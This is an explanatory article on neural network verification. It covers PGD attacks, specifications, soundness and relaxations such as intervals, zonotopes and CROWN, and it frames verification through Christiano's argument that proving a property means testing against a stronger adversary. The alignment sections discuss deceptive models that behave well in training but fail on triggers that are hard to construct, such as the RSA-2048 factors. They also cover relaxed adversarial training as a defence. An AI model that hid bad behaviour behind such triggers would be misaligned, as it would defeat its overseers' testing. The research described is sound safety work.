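# Neural network verification as robustness to an adversary who can change internal activations

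## Networks, attacks and proofs

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by a barely visible amount, or all the positions and speeds at which two aircraft could approach each other. Testing checks finitely many of these inputs, while a verifier (the program that does the proving) uses the network's weights to cover all of them at once. Most verifiers do this by proving a stronger claim than necessary, one that also holds for internal states that no input produces.

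*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea of proving programs correct to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials was correct. Such a proof needs a mathematical definition of the right answer, and most tasks given to neural networks don't have one. Nobody can write down what makes an image a picture of a cat, for example. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties that they can define. The most studied is robustness, the requirement that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged.

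### What a network computes

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input, for example the brightness of each pixel. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The usual choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

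$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write a layer as $V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$, where $V_i$ is the list of values in layer $i$, $W_i$ the table of weights and $B_i$ the list of biases. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The output layer often has no ReLU. In a classifier, it holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

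An activation is the value a neuron takes while the network processes an input. (The literature also calls the ReLU an "activation function", but that function is the same for every input.) Once training has set the weights and biases, the input alone determines every activation. Two neurons that receive the same input therefore can't vary independently, but verifiers often ignore this dependence to run faster.

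Each ReLU is either on and passes its sum through, or off and outputs 0. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function of its input. Verifying ReLU networks is difficult only because the pattern is not known in advance.

### Attacks

An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong even though it is very close to one the network gets right. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering such examples and describes an explosive growth in research on the security of neural networks since then.

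*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines "very close" by fixing a set of allowed perturbations around each input $x$. The common choice lets each coordinate move independently by at most some small $\varepsilon$, which gives a region called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The paper also uses a loss function $L$, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker tries to find the point in the ball where the loss is highest.

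Finding the exact maximum is hard, because the loss goes up and down irregularly across the ball. Attackers climb instead. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (descent on the negative of the loss, so in effect an ascent):

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker for each coordinate whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
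3. Move every coordinate by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any coordinate that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit, and return to step 2.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and $\Pi$ is the pulling-back of step 4. The attack succeeds if it reaches a point that the network misclassifies. If it hasn't done so after a set number of rounds, the attacker starts again from another random point.

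PGD works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that their experiments don't rule out isolated points with a far higher loss, which would be hard to find with gradient methods.

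### Specifications

A specification consists of a set of permitted situations and a condition that the output must meet in all of them. In ordinary verification, a situation is just an input. Albarghouthi calls the two parts the precondition and the postcondition, and notes that properties in this form constrain the network's inputs and outputs but not how it computes one from the other.

His image example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. Let $c$ denote one picture of a 7.

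- Permitted inputs: every picture whose pixels each lie within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel of $c$.
- Output condition: the network gives the picture the same label as $c$.

A verifier needs the condition on the network's output written as an inequality. If $f_i(x)$ is the score for class $i$ on input $x$ and the correct class is 7, the condition is $f_7(x) - f_i(x) > 0$ for every class $i \neq 7$.

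The aircraft example comes from Katz and colleagues, who studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, which are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One specification covers the case where the other aircraft is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system.

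- Permitted inputs: a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second.
- Output condition: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for a network because its inputs vary continuously, so a faulty region can lie between any two tested points.

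Writing the specification is a large part of the work, and the specification can be wrong. A second ACAS Xu property required that, in the same far-and-slow situations, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied. The networks were mostly repeating their previous advice, which was eventually judged acceptable, so the fault was in the property. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think specification is harder than verification.

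Once written, though, a specification is an ordinary file. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, which uses the standard formats ONNX for networks and VNNLIB for specifications.

### Soundness and completeness

A counterexample is an input that the specification permits but for which the output condition fails. An adversarial example is a counterexample to a robustness specification. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a real counterexample.

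A verifier that is both sound and complete would settle every question, and such verifiers exist for ReLU networks. One is Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues. They tested whether an ACAS Xu network's advice stays the same when every input coordinate may move by up to $\delta$ from a chosen point. For one such point, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a change of advice for $\delta = 0.05$ and 609 seconds to prove that there is none for $\delta = 0.025$. The safe radius at that point is therefore between these two values, and further runs could narrow the range to any desired precision.

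Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Reluplex took a total of about 110 hours to prove the property about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the remaining four. Meng and colleagues write that tool builders therefore usually give up one of three things, soundness, completeness or finishing in reasonable time, and that for larger networks most give up completeness.

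An attack that finds no counterexample establishes little for certain. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show this in *SoundnessBench*. They trained each of 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs but resist PGD everywhere else nearby. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attack strategies. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that neither attack found. These inputs were on average within a thousandth of the decision boundary on the two networks where this was measured, so the region where the network is wrong is tiny and a climbing attack has little to guide it there.

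Zhou and colleagues hid those counterexamples on purpose, so ordinary training may not produce anything like them. But there is some evidence that attacks miss adversarial examples on ordinary networks too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a complete verifier and compares it with a strong gradient-based attack. The verifier found more adversarial examples across all the training methods and architectures in the comparison. For one MNIST classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and produced a certificate, a checkable proof that none exists, for each of the rest.

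A failed proof is just as inconclusive. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that incomplete analysers stay sound by over-approximating, which means they consider every behaviour the program can have and some that it can't. If the output condition holds for all of these behaviours, it holds for the real ones. If it fails, it may fail only for behaviours that never occur, in which case the result is a false alarm about a correct program. Some verifiers return a candidate counterexample when a proof fails. If the candidate is a concrete input, running the network on it shows whether the counterexample is real. If it isn't, the property may still be true or false.

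Even if a verifier's algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark on which no participant could find a counterexample. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find more false proofs. On one network with nine of these counterexamples, two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported all nine false properties as proved in one of their operating modes. Both relied on a library that mishandled a type of averaging layer. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The α,β-CROWN team then proposed a benchmark of this kind for the next competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every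 instance in it has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

Rounding is another gap. Katz and colleagues proved Reluplex sound for exact arithmetic but ran it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and they say their safeguards against rounding error don't guarantee soundness.

### A small network

One network is small enough to check by hand and will serve as the example from here on. Its input is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

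$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = a - b$$

The specification permits every $x$ from −1 to 1 and requires that $y$ is at most 0.4.

The property holds with a margin. The two hidden neurons compute the same function of the same input, so $a$ and $b$ are always equal and $y$ is 0 for every $x$. For example, both activations are 0.7 at $x = 0.7$ and 0 at $x = -0.3$.

PGD can't prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.4. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $x$ is zero wherever the attack starts, so the attack never moves and ends without a counterexample. PGD also found no counterexample on the networks where Zhou and colleagues had hidden one, so its failure to find one doesn't show that none exists.

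A complete verifier can prove the property by going through the on/off patterns of the two neurons one at a time:

| Neuron $a$ | Neuron $b$ | Inputs that fit the pattern | Output $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | $0 \le x \le 1$ | $x - x = 0$ |
| off | off | $-1 \le x \le 0$ | $0 - 0 = 0$ |
| on | off | only $x = 0$ | $0$ |
| off | on | only $x = 0$ | $0$ |

Within each row the network is linear, and the four rows cover every permitted input. This is quick with two neurons, but the same procedure on one ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, would have up to $2^{300}$ rows. Reluplex needs far fewer because it splits into cases only where it has to. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest.

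## Why a proof can be seen as a test against a stronger adversary

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend), argued that attacking a model and proving things about it are two versions of one problem. He was thinking of powerful systems that could do irreversible damage quickly. A good average on the training data isn't enough for such a system, so he wanted a model that never gives an output that a capable overseer would judge catastrophic. His argument has three steps:

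1. An adversary that must find a concrete input will miss some failures, however long it searches.
2. The direct way to show that there is nothing to find is to go through all the inputs one by one, and that list is exponentially long.
3. A proof can be far shorter than the list if it also covers extra situations that no input produces. An adversary who may use these situations is stronger than one who needs an input, and the proof exists only if the stronger adversary fails too.

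### Failures that are hard to construct

For the first step, Christiano supposes that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The 25th failure then takes more than a year and the 26th more than two, so an adversary with twice the computing power finds only one more failure in the same time. The world is much more complicated than any training procedure and will eventually produce failures that the adversary never found.

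An adversary may know exactly how a model fails and still be unable to trigger the failure. Christiano's example is a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model can recognize the factors with one multiplication, but nobody knows what they are. An adversary could therefore read and understand the model's entire program and still be unable to write down an input that triggers the bad behavior. If someone publishes the factors after the model is in use, the model will misbehave on any input that contains them. Factoring RSA-2048 may take a long time. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the engineer Eric Lu set a record by factoring RSA-260, which has only 260 digits.

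The example is contrived, but Evan Hubinger generalizes it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. Hubinger worries about deceptive models, which behave well in training because they plan to do something else later. These models would have a reason to look for such a condition. It might even be one that nobody knows to be possible, such as an input whose SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit fingerprint) is all zeros. The adversary then can't show that the failure could happen.

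Searching for inputs that make a model fail also has limits when nothing is hiding the failures. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training, in which an adversary finds inputs that a model gets wrong and the developers train the model on them. The paper's acknowledgments credit Christiano with proposing the project. The task was to continue a story without injuring anyone in it. A language model read three sentences and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected any proposal that it judged to contain an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

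Failures were already rare before adversarial training. The team set the classifier to reject more than half of all proposals, which barely reduced quality, since raters preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time. With that setting, an injury got through in an estimated 0.003% of cases on ordinary stories. Finding one failure by random sampling would have required labeling about 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000.

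Deliberate search was much cheaper. The team used three kinds of adversary: unaided contractors, a program that paraphrased text, and contractors with a tool that helped them rewrite a passage until the classifier missed the injury. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes and about $8 to find each failure. After the team trained the classifier on several thousand adversarial examples, contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes, and unaided contractors needed three times as long as before. The estimated failure rate on ordinary stories went from 0.003% to 0.002%, but the error bars were too large to call that an improvement.

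Adversarial training made failures slower to find, but a contractor could still find one in under half an hour. The results were weaker than the team had hoped, and it later called its first public account of the project too positive. The classifier was small even for 2022, with 304 million parameters, and the team had only 4,900 labels from the tool-assisted attacks. A larger model might learn more from the same examples, so the experiment doesn't settle how well the method would work today. It does show that a model can fail very rarely on ordinary inputs and still have failures that a motivated person can find quickly.

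Ziegler's team named a relaxed version of adversarial training as a next step. Their example was a model that fails when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. An adversary might know about this failure, but it can't compute such a chain, so it needs another way to report the failure.

### The dual of the search

Many optimization problems come in pairs. One problem is to find the largest value a quantity can take. The other, called the dual, is to find the smallest provable upper bound on that quantity. A solution to the dual therefore limits how large a value the first problem can yield.

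If the search is for an input on which the model behaves badly, Christiano's dual is an explicit list of all inputs, showing that the model behaves well on each. This list is far too long to write out, even for the MNIST example. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels and may change by up to 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can take at least 26 levels, which gives more than $10^{1100}$ pictures around a single handwritten 7.

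Proofs avoid the list, and the small network with $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y = a - b$ shows how. Since $x$ is at most 1, $a$ is at most 1. Since ReLU never outputs a negative number, $b$ is at least 0. Therefore

$$y = a - b \le 1 - 0 = 1$$

This one line covers infinitely many inputs, but it also covers the combination $a = 1$, $b = 0$, which no input produces because the two neurons are always equal. An adversary who could set $a$ and $b$ separately to anything between 0 and 1 would choose that combination and get $y = 1$. The upper bound from the proof is therefore the highest $y$ this stronger adversary can reach. That bound would be enough if the specification required $y \le 1.2$, but it requires $y \le 0.4$, so the proof fails even though the property is true.

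Christiano's general claim is that every proof system has an adversary of this kind. He gives three cases.

The first is linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The proof above is a tiny example, since it adds the constraints $a \le 1$ and $-b \le 0$. Christiano describes the adversary for certain proofs of this type as attacking an extrapolation of the model. In the small network, the formula $a - b$ can still be computed when the adversary supplies values that the earlier layer could never produce.

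Sum-of-squares proofs derive inequalities from the fact that a square is never negative. Take three numbers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and let $D$ be the number of pairs that differ. With only two values available, at least one pair must match, so $D$ is at most 2. A proof that uses only squares of linear expressions gets a weaker result:

$$D = \frac{9}{4} - \frac{(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)^2}{4} \le \frac{9}{4}$$

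The adversary's answer is a pseudodistribution, a table of averages that passes every check available to the proof system although no real random process has those averages. Here, each pair of coins differs three quarters of the time, so 2.25 pairs differ on average. No three real coins can do this, but the average of every squared linear expression is non-negative, so the proof system can't exclude the table. Adding squares of quadratic expressions excludes it and gives the correct maximum of 2, so a longer proof corresponds to a weaker adversary.

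The third case is first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. A statement has a proof from a set of axioms exactly when it holds in every structure that satisfies those axioms, which logicians call a "model" of the axioms. The adversary therefore only needs to find one such structure that contains an attack. Christiano points out that this differs from the original search only in the infinite case. For instance, the usual axioms of arithmetic also hold in structures with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. An attack at one of these extra numbers blocks the proof, even though nobody could feed such a number to a program.

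Whether enlarging the set of attacks makes the search easier depends on the shape of the enlarged set. The activations that a real network can reach form a region folded into a huge number of pieces, and a climbing attack such as PGD can get stuck on any of them. Verifiers usually replace this region with a convex one, which has no dents or holes. When the quantity to maximize is linear, an attacker who climbs inside a convex region can't get stuck below the maximum. Convexity also makes short certificates possible. The drawback is the kind of false alarm seen in the small network, which gets worse as the verifier adds more freedom.

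### From attack to certified bound

Proof and attack fit into a single chain of inequalities. Let $X$ be the set of permitted inputs, and let $S$ be an enlarged set of internal situations that contains everything the inputs in $X$ can produce. Let $\ell$ be a loss that exceeds some threshold exactly when the output condition fails. If an attack has found the input $\hat{x}$ and a verifier has proved the bound $B$, then

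$$\ell(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} \ell(x) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S} \ell(s) \;\le\; B$$

From left to right, these are the loss found by the attack, the true worst case, the worst case over the relaxation, and the certified bound. The first inequality holds because the attack's input is one of the permitted ones. The second holds because $S$ contains every situation the permitted inputs produce, so the maximum over $S$ can't be lower than the true worst case. The third holds because the verifier is sound, and it may be strict because a verifier can save time by stopping at a valid upper bound that isn't the lowest one.

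For the small network, with $y$ as the loss and 0.4 as the threshold, the four numbers are 0, 0, 1 and 1. All of the slack is between the second and third numbers, that is, between what changing the input can achieve and what the relaxed adversary can achieve.

A user usually sees only the two ends of the chain. If the left end is above the threshold, the attack has found a real counterexample. If the right end is at or below the threshold, the property is proved. Otherwise the question is open, and the two ends alone don't show which of the three gaps is the cause.

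Each gap can be large. Zhou and colleagues created the first gap in their networks by planting counterexamples that strong attacks missed. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the second gap, noting that earlier relaxations gave loose bounds for networks not trained with the relaxation in mind. It proposes a tighter relaxation, which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained with other methods.

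### Two meanings of "limiting case"

Calling verification the limiting case of adversarial testing can mean two things, which correspond to approaching the true worst case from opposite ends of the chain.

A stronger adversary can be one with an unlimited search over real inputs. An attacker with more restarts and more steps finds higher losses, which approach the true worst case. Complete verifiers such as Reluplex find that worst case, and their final answer depends only on activations that some input can produce, but they are slow. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, which Christiano cites, reports that an exact answer can take up to several hours or longer for one example, even on small networks with a few hundred hidden units. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes exact methods as prohibitively difficult to scale even to medium-sized networks.

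A stronger adversary can also mean one with more options, which is what Christiano has in mind. An incomplete verifier enlarges the set the adversary can choose from until the best choice is easy to compute, rather than searching the real inputs more thoroughly. If the enlarged set stays the same, extra computing time doesn't close the gap between the verifier's bound and the true worst case. In the small network, an adversary who can set $a$ and $b$ independently can always reach $y = 1$, so lowering the bound requires shrinking the set or dividing the problem into cases.

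The choice of attack set is independent of the choice between searching and proving, so there are four combinations:

| Situations open to the adversary | Search | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real inputs only | Ordinary attack, such as PGD. Success means that the property is false. Failure leaves the question open. | Complete verification. Success means that the property is true. If it is false, the verifier finds a real counterexample, given enough time. |
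| Enlarged set | Attack by a relaxed adversary. Success means that the network misbehaves in some situation, possibly one that no input produces. Failure leaves the question open. | Incomplete verification. Success means that the property is true, and that it also holds in the extra situations. Failure leaves the question open. |

Searching an enlarged set settles nothing about real inputs, whether or not it finds a failure, but it is useful when proofs are out of reach and ordinary attacks are too weak. In the RSA-2048 example, an adversary that can alter internal activations can switch on the neuron that represents "the factors are present" without knowing the factors, then watch what the model does next. This can reveal a failure that no search over inputs would have found, and the developers can then train against it. However, the right change may be hard to find, because a model could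 spread the check over many neurons in an obfuscated form, so that only large changes to the activations would imitate its result.

### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano also proposed a version of the stronger adversary that doesn't change the activations. Instead of supplying an input, this adversary describes a situation, and the description is called a pseudo-input. An example for the RSA model is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A checker judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in a situation that fits the description, and training penalizes the model if it would. Acceptable behavior is a weaker requirement than good performance. Hubinger explains in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that a model can make an honest mistake or fail to do anything interesting and still be acceptable.

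Hubinger quotes two conditions that Christiano set for this scheme:

- The model can still avoid unacceptable behavior on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- If there are pseudo-inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary can easily find one.

The first condition is close to what this text calls satisfiability, the requirement that a useful network can behave acceptably under everything the adversary may do. Christiano asks for slightly more, since such a network must also be easy enough to obtain. The condition rules out some descriptions. Hubinger's example of an illegitimate pseudo-input is a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone. No model can behave well in a situation defined by its own bad behavior. (Hubinger's own scheme weights pseudo-inputs by their probability, which reduces the need for such exclusions.)

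Christiano's second condition is about how easy the search is, whereas coverage requires the adversary's options to include the internal effect of every real input that matters. A scheme could meet the second condition without having coverage if its pseudo-inputs were easy to search but left out the RSA case. Coverage does appear in his 2018 argument, where he considers letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation and wants it to be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally. He adds that an adversary with too much power could trivially cause a catastrophe, which is the reason for requiring satisfiability.

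The two requirements conflict. Someone who keeps giving the adversary more options, to be sure of covering all real failures, will at some point include options that no useful model can withstand. For example, a model may contain a part that predicts what a hostile opponent will do. An adversary who can change the activations could route those predictions to the output and make a harmless model look dangerous.

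Pseudo-inputs also shift work onto the checker, which has to predict behavior on inputs it can't see. Hubinger gives this job to an amplified version of the model, which has extra help that makes it more capable. This works only if the amplified version is trustworthy, which he treats as a separate problem.

### When nobody can write the specification

Christiano listed two obstacles to verification: interesting models are very hard to verify, and it is unclear what to verify. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the second looked fatal unless other methods helped. He thought much of the difficulty of AI safety is that nobody can write down a good specification of what people want. For example, "never do anything catastrophic" can't be written as an inequality like $y \le 0.4$.

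One of Christiano's proposals was to use a trained model of the overseer as the specification. That model could be slow, because nobody would need it after verification. Verification would then turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one, but the slow model would still have to be made reliable first. His answer was to build overseers in stages, each from an earlier one already trusted, which leaves the first stage to be secured in some other way. He considered none of his proposals satisfactory alone.

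Shah accepted that verification could in theory pass a guarantee from one model to another, but he expected it to take a great deal of compute. Most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification. Christiano replied that running the specification here would take somewhat more compute than running the model, which should make verification only somewhat more compute-intensive. Shah then argued that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries to the specification than training does, and that the ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment.

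Christiano doubted that this holds in general. If the property is easy to satisfy, so that some model close to any given model has it, and the task takes up almost all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the total resources needed. Shah agreed that his own objection wasn't a clear obstruction. Neither of them had measurements, and Christiano's reply depends on catastrophe being easy to avoid. He had reason to hope it is, since he asked only for acceptable behavior. But robustness to small changes in an image isn't easy in this sense, and networks trained in the ordinary way often lack it.

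Christiano's last proposal was to verify without a specification. The developers would start with an external checker that recognizes catastrophic behavior, such as a person who reads the model's outputs. They would extend this checker to the enlarged set of situations, then run the relaxed adversary against it. If verification succeeded, Christiano expected the dual to have "a subtle statistical interpretation"; it would no longer be a traditional certificate. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, has since planned to estimate the frequency of catastrophe.

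The hard part is extending the checker, though this is easy for the small network because $y \le 0.4$ can be evaluated at $a = 1$, $b = 0$ just as it can at any real input. A person who judges written answers has no such formula. If the adversary presents a pseudodistribution, that person has to judge a table of averages instead of a single answer, and the averages may not match any collection of real answers.

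## How verifiers enlarge the adversary's choices

For the small network, where $y = a - b$, the relaxation determines which pairs of activations the adversary may use. The main methods differ in how much freedom they give the adversary and in how long the worst case takes to compute.

All the methods below need limits $l$ and $u$ on each neuron's input, the weighted sum before the ReLU. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is on for every permitted input to the network, and if $u \le 0$, it is always off. In both cases the neuron is stable, and its ReLU acts as a linear function. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, where $l < 0 < u$. Both hidden neurons of the small network are unstable, with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$.

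### Intervals

The cheapest method stores only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes $z = \sum_j w_j v_j + c$, where each $v_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. Then

$$z \;\le\; \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j + c$$

The adversary reaches this upper limit by setting every $v_j$ with a positive weight to its highest value and every $v_j$ with a negative weight to its lowest. Swapping $u_j$ and $l_j$ gives the lower limit. The ReLU then maps the range $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$, and the verifier repeats the calculation for the next layer. The computation takes a few times as much compute as one run of the network.

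Interval analysis lets each neuron vary independently within its range, even though all neurons depend on the same input. For the small network, it gives the bound $y \le 1$ from the earlier proof.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two inputs, the distance $d$ to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach $\theta$, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes $2d + 3\theta$, another computes $d + \theta$, and the output is the first minus the second, a steering angle that must not exceed 20. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 11 to 27 for $2d + 3\theta$ and 5 to 11 for $d + \theta$, so its upper bound on the output is $27 - 5 = 22$. But no input produces both 27 and 5, because 27 requires $d = 6$ and $\theta = 5$, while 5 requires $d = 4$ and $\theta = 1$.

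Their verifier, ReluVal, can remove this false alarm in two ways. The first is to keep formulas instead of numbers. Both neurons are always on here, so the output is exactly $d + 2\theta$, which ranges from 6 to 16. The second is to split the input range and bound each piece separately. With $\theta$ split at 3, plain intervals give a maximum of 16 for the smaller angles and 20 for the larger ones, which is just enough to remove the false alarm. Keeping formulas reduced the error in the output bounds by about 86% compared with plain intervals, and ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. However, ReluVal can't carry an exact linear formula through an unstable ReLU, so it uses numeric bounds there, which don't record how the neuron depends on the input.

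### Straight lines

A verifier can keep part of that tie by enclosing the unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line runs from the point where the ReLU's input is $l$ to the point where it is $u$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l)$$

For the small network this gives $a \le (x+1)/2$. The simplest lower line is the parallel one through the origin, $a \ge x/2$. The adversary may now put $a$ anywhere in the slanted strip between these lines, so if $x$ is high, $a$ must be fairly high too.

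Sets built from such strips are zonotopes. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, describe a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube. Each activation is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of shared variables, and each of those variables ranges from −1 to 1. In the small network:

$$a = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 e_a, \qquad b = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 e_b$$

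The variables $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the errors from replacing each ReLU with a line. They are the freedom that the verifier adds, because it lets them vary independently of the network's input. The $x$ terms cancel in the difference, so $y = (e_a - e_b)/4$, which is at most 0.5. This bound proves that $y$ is at most 0.7, but not that it is at most 0.4. In a larger network, each unstable neuron adds an error variable that the verifier has to carry through the later layers.

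The lower line doesn't have to be parallel to the upper one, because any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. The verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly choose between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, whichever leaves less area between the lines. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that these verifiers can get better results than those with parallel lines. The small network is an exception, because both choices leave the same area and both give bad bounds. With $b \ge 0$, the bound is $y \le (x+1)/2$, which reaches 1 at $x = 1$. With $b \ge x$, it is $y \le (1-x)/2$, which reaches 1 at $x = -1$.

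α-CROWN treats $\alpha$ as something to optimize. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe how it extends a bound by one layer:

1. Use the bounds for the earlier layers to compute $l$ and $u$ for each neuron in the new layer.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line, leaving the slope $\alpha$ open where there is a choice.
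3. Substitute the lines into the quantity to be bounded, which turns it into a linear function of the layer before. Repeat until only the network's input remains.

The worst case of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to read off. The verifier then adjusts $\alpha$ by gradient steps to improve the result. For the small network, substitution gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x \;\le\; \frac12 + \left|\frac12 - \alpha\right|$$

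The best choice, $\alpha = 1/2$, lowers the bound from 1 to 0.5. Every value of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting $\alpha$ at any time and remain sound.

### The triangle

The tightest convex set for a single ReLU uses the upper line together with both extreme lower lines:

$$\mathrm{out} \ge 0, \qquad \mathrm{out} \ge z, \qquad \mathrm{out} \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)$$

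When the neuron's activation is plotted against its input, these three conditions define a triangle whose lower two sides are the ReLU itself. Unlike the strip, the triangle excludes negative activations. It is also the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph.

In the small network, $a$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $b$ is at least $\max(0, x)$, so

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \max(0, x)$$

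The right-hand side is 0 at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and peaks at 0.5 when $x = 0$, so the adversary's best move is $x = 0$, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$. The triangle does no better here than the strip or the optimized lines because, with $x$ fixed, it still lets the adversary choose each neuron's value independently of the other.

Finding the worst case over many triangles requires solving a linear program, which takes longer than substituting lines. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, timed both methods on a network for handwritten digits with layers of 100 neurons. DeepPoly, which substitutes lines, took 0.7 seconds per image, and the linear program took 50.5 seconds. Of the first 1,000 test images, DeepPoly verified 160 and the linear program verified 201. An attack failed on 842 of the images, so at most 842 were robust.

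### The barrier for one neuron at a time

Some verifiers relax each ReLU separately and maximize over the result, while others work with the dual problem. Salman and colleagues proved that neither kind can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the tightest convex set for each neuron. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the small network the barrier is at 0.5, so no method of either kind can prove "at most 0.4" without splitting the problem into cases.

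To find out how much this matters in practice, they computed the limit. This requires solving separate linear programs for each hidden neuron to find its tightest possible $l$ and $u$. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran PGD to find real errors and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The solver uses mixed-integer programming, in which each ReLU has a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the ReLU is on. When the solver ran out of time, it gave a range for the true error.

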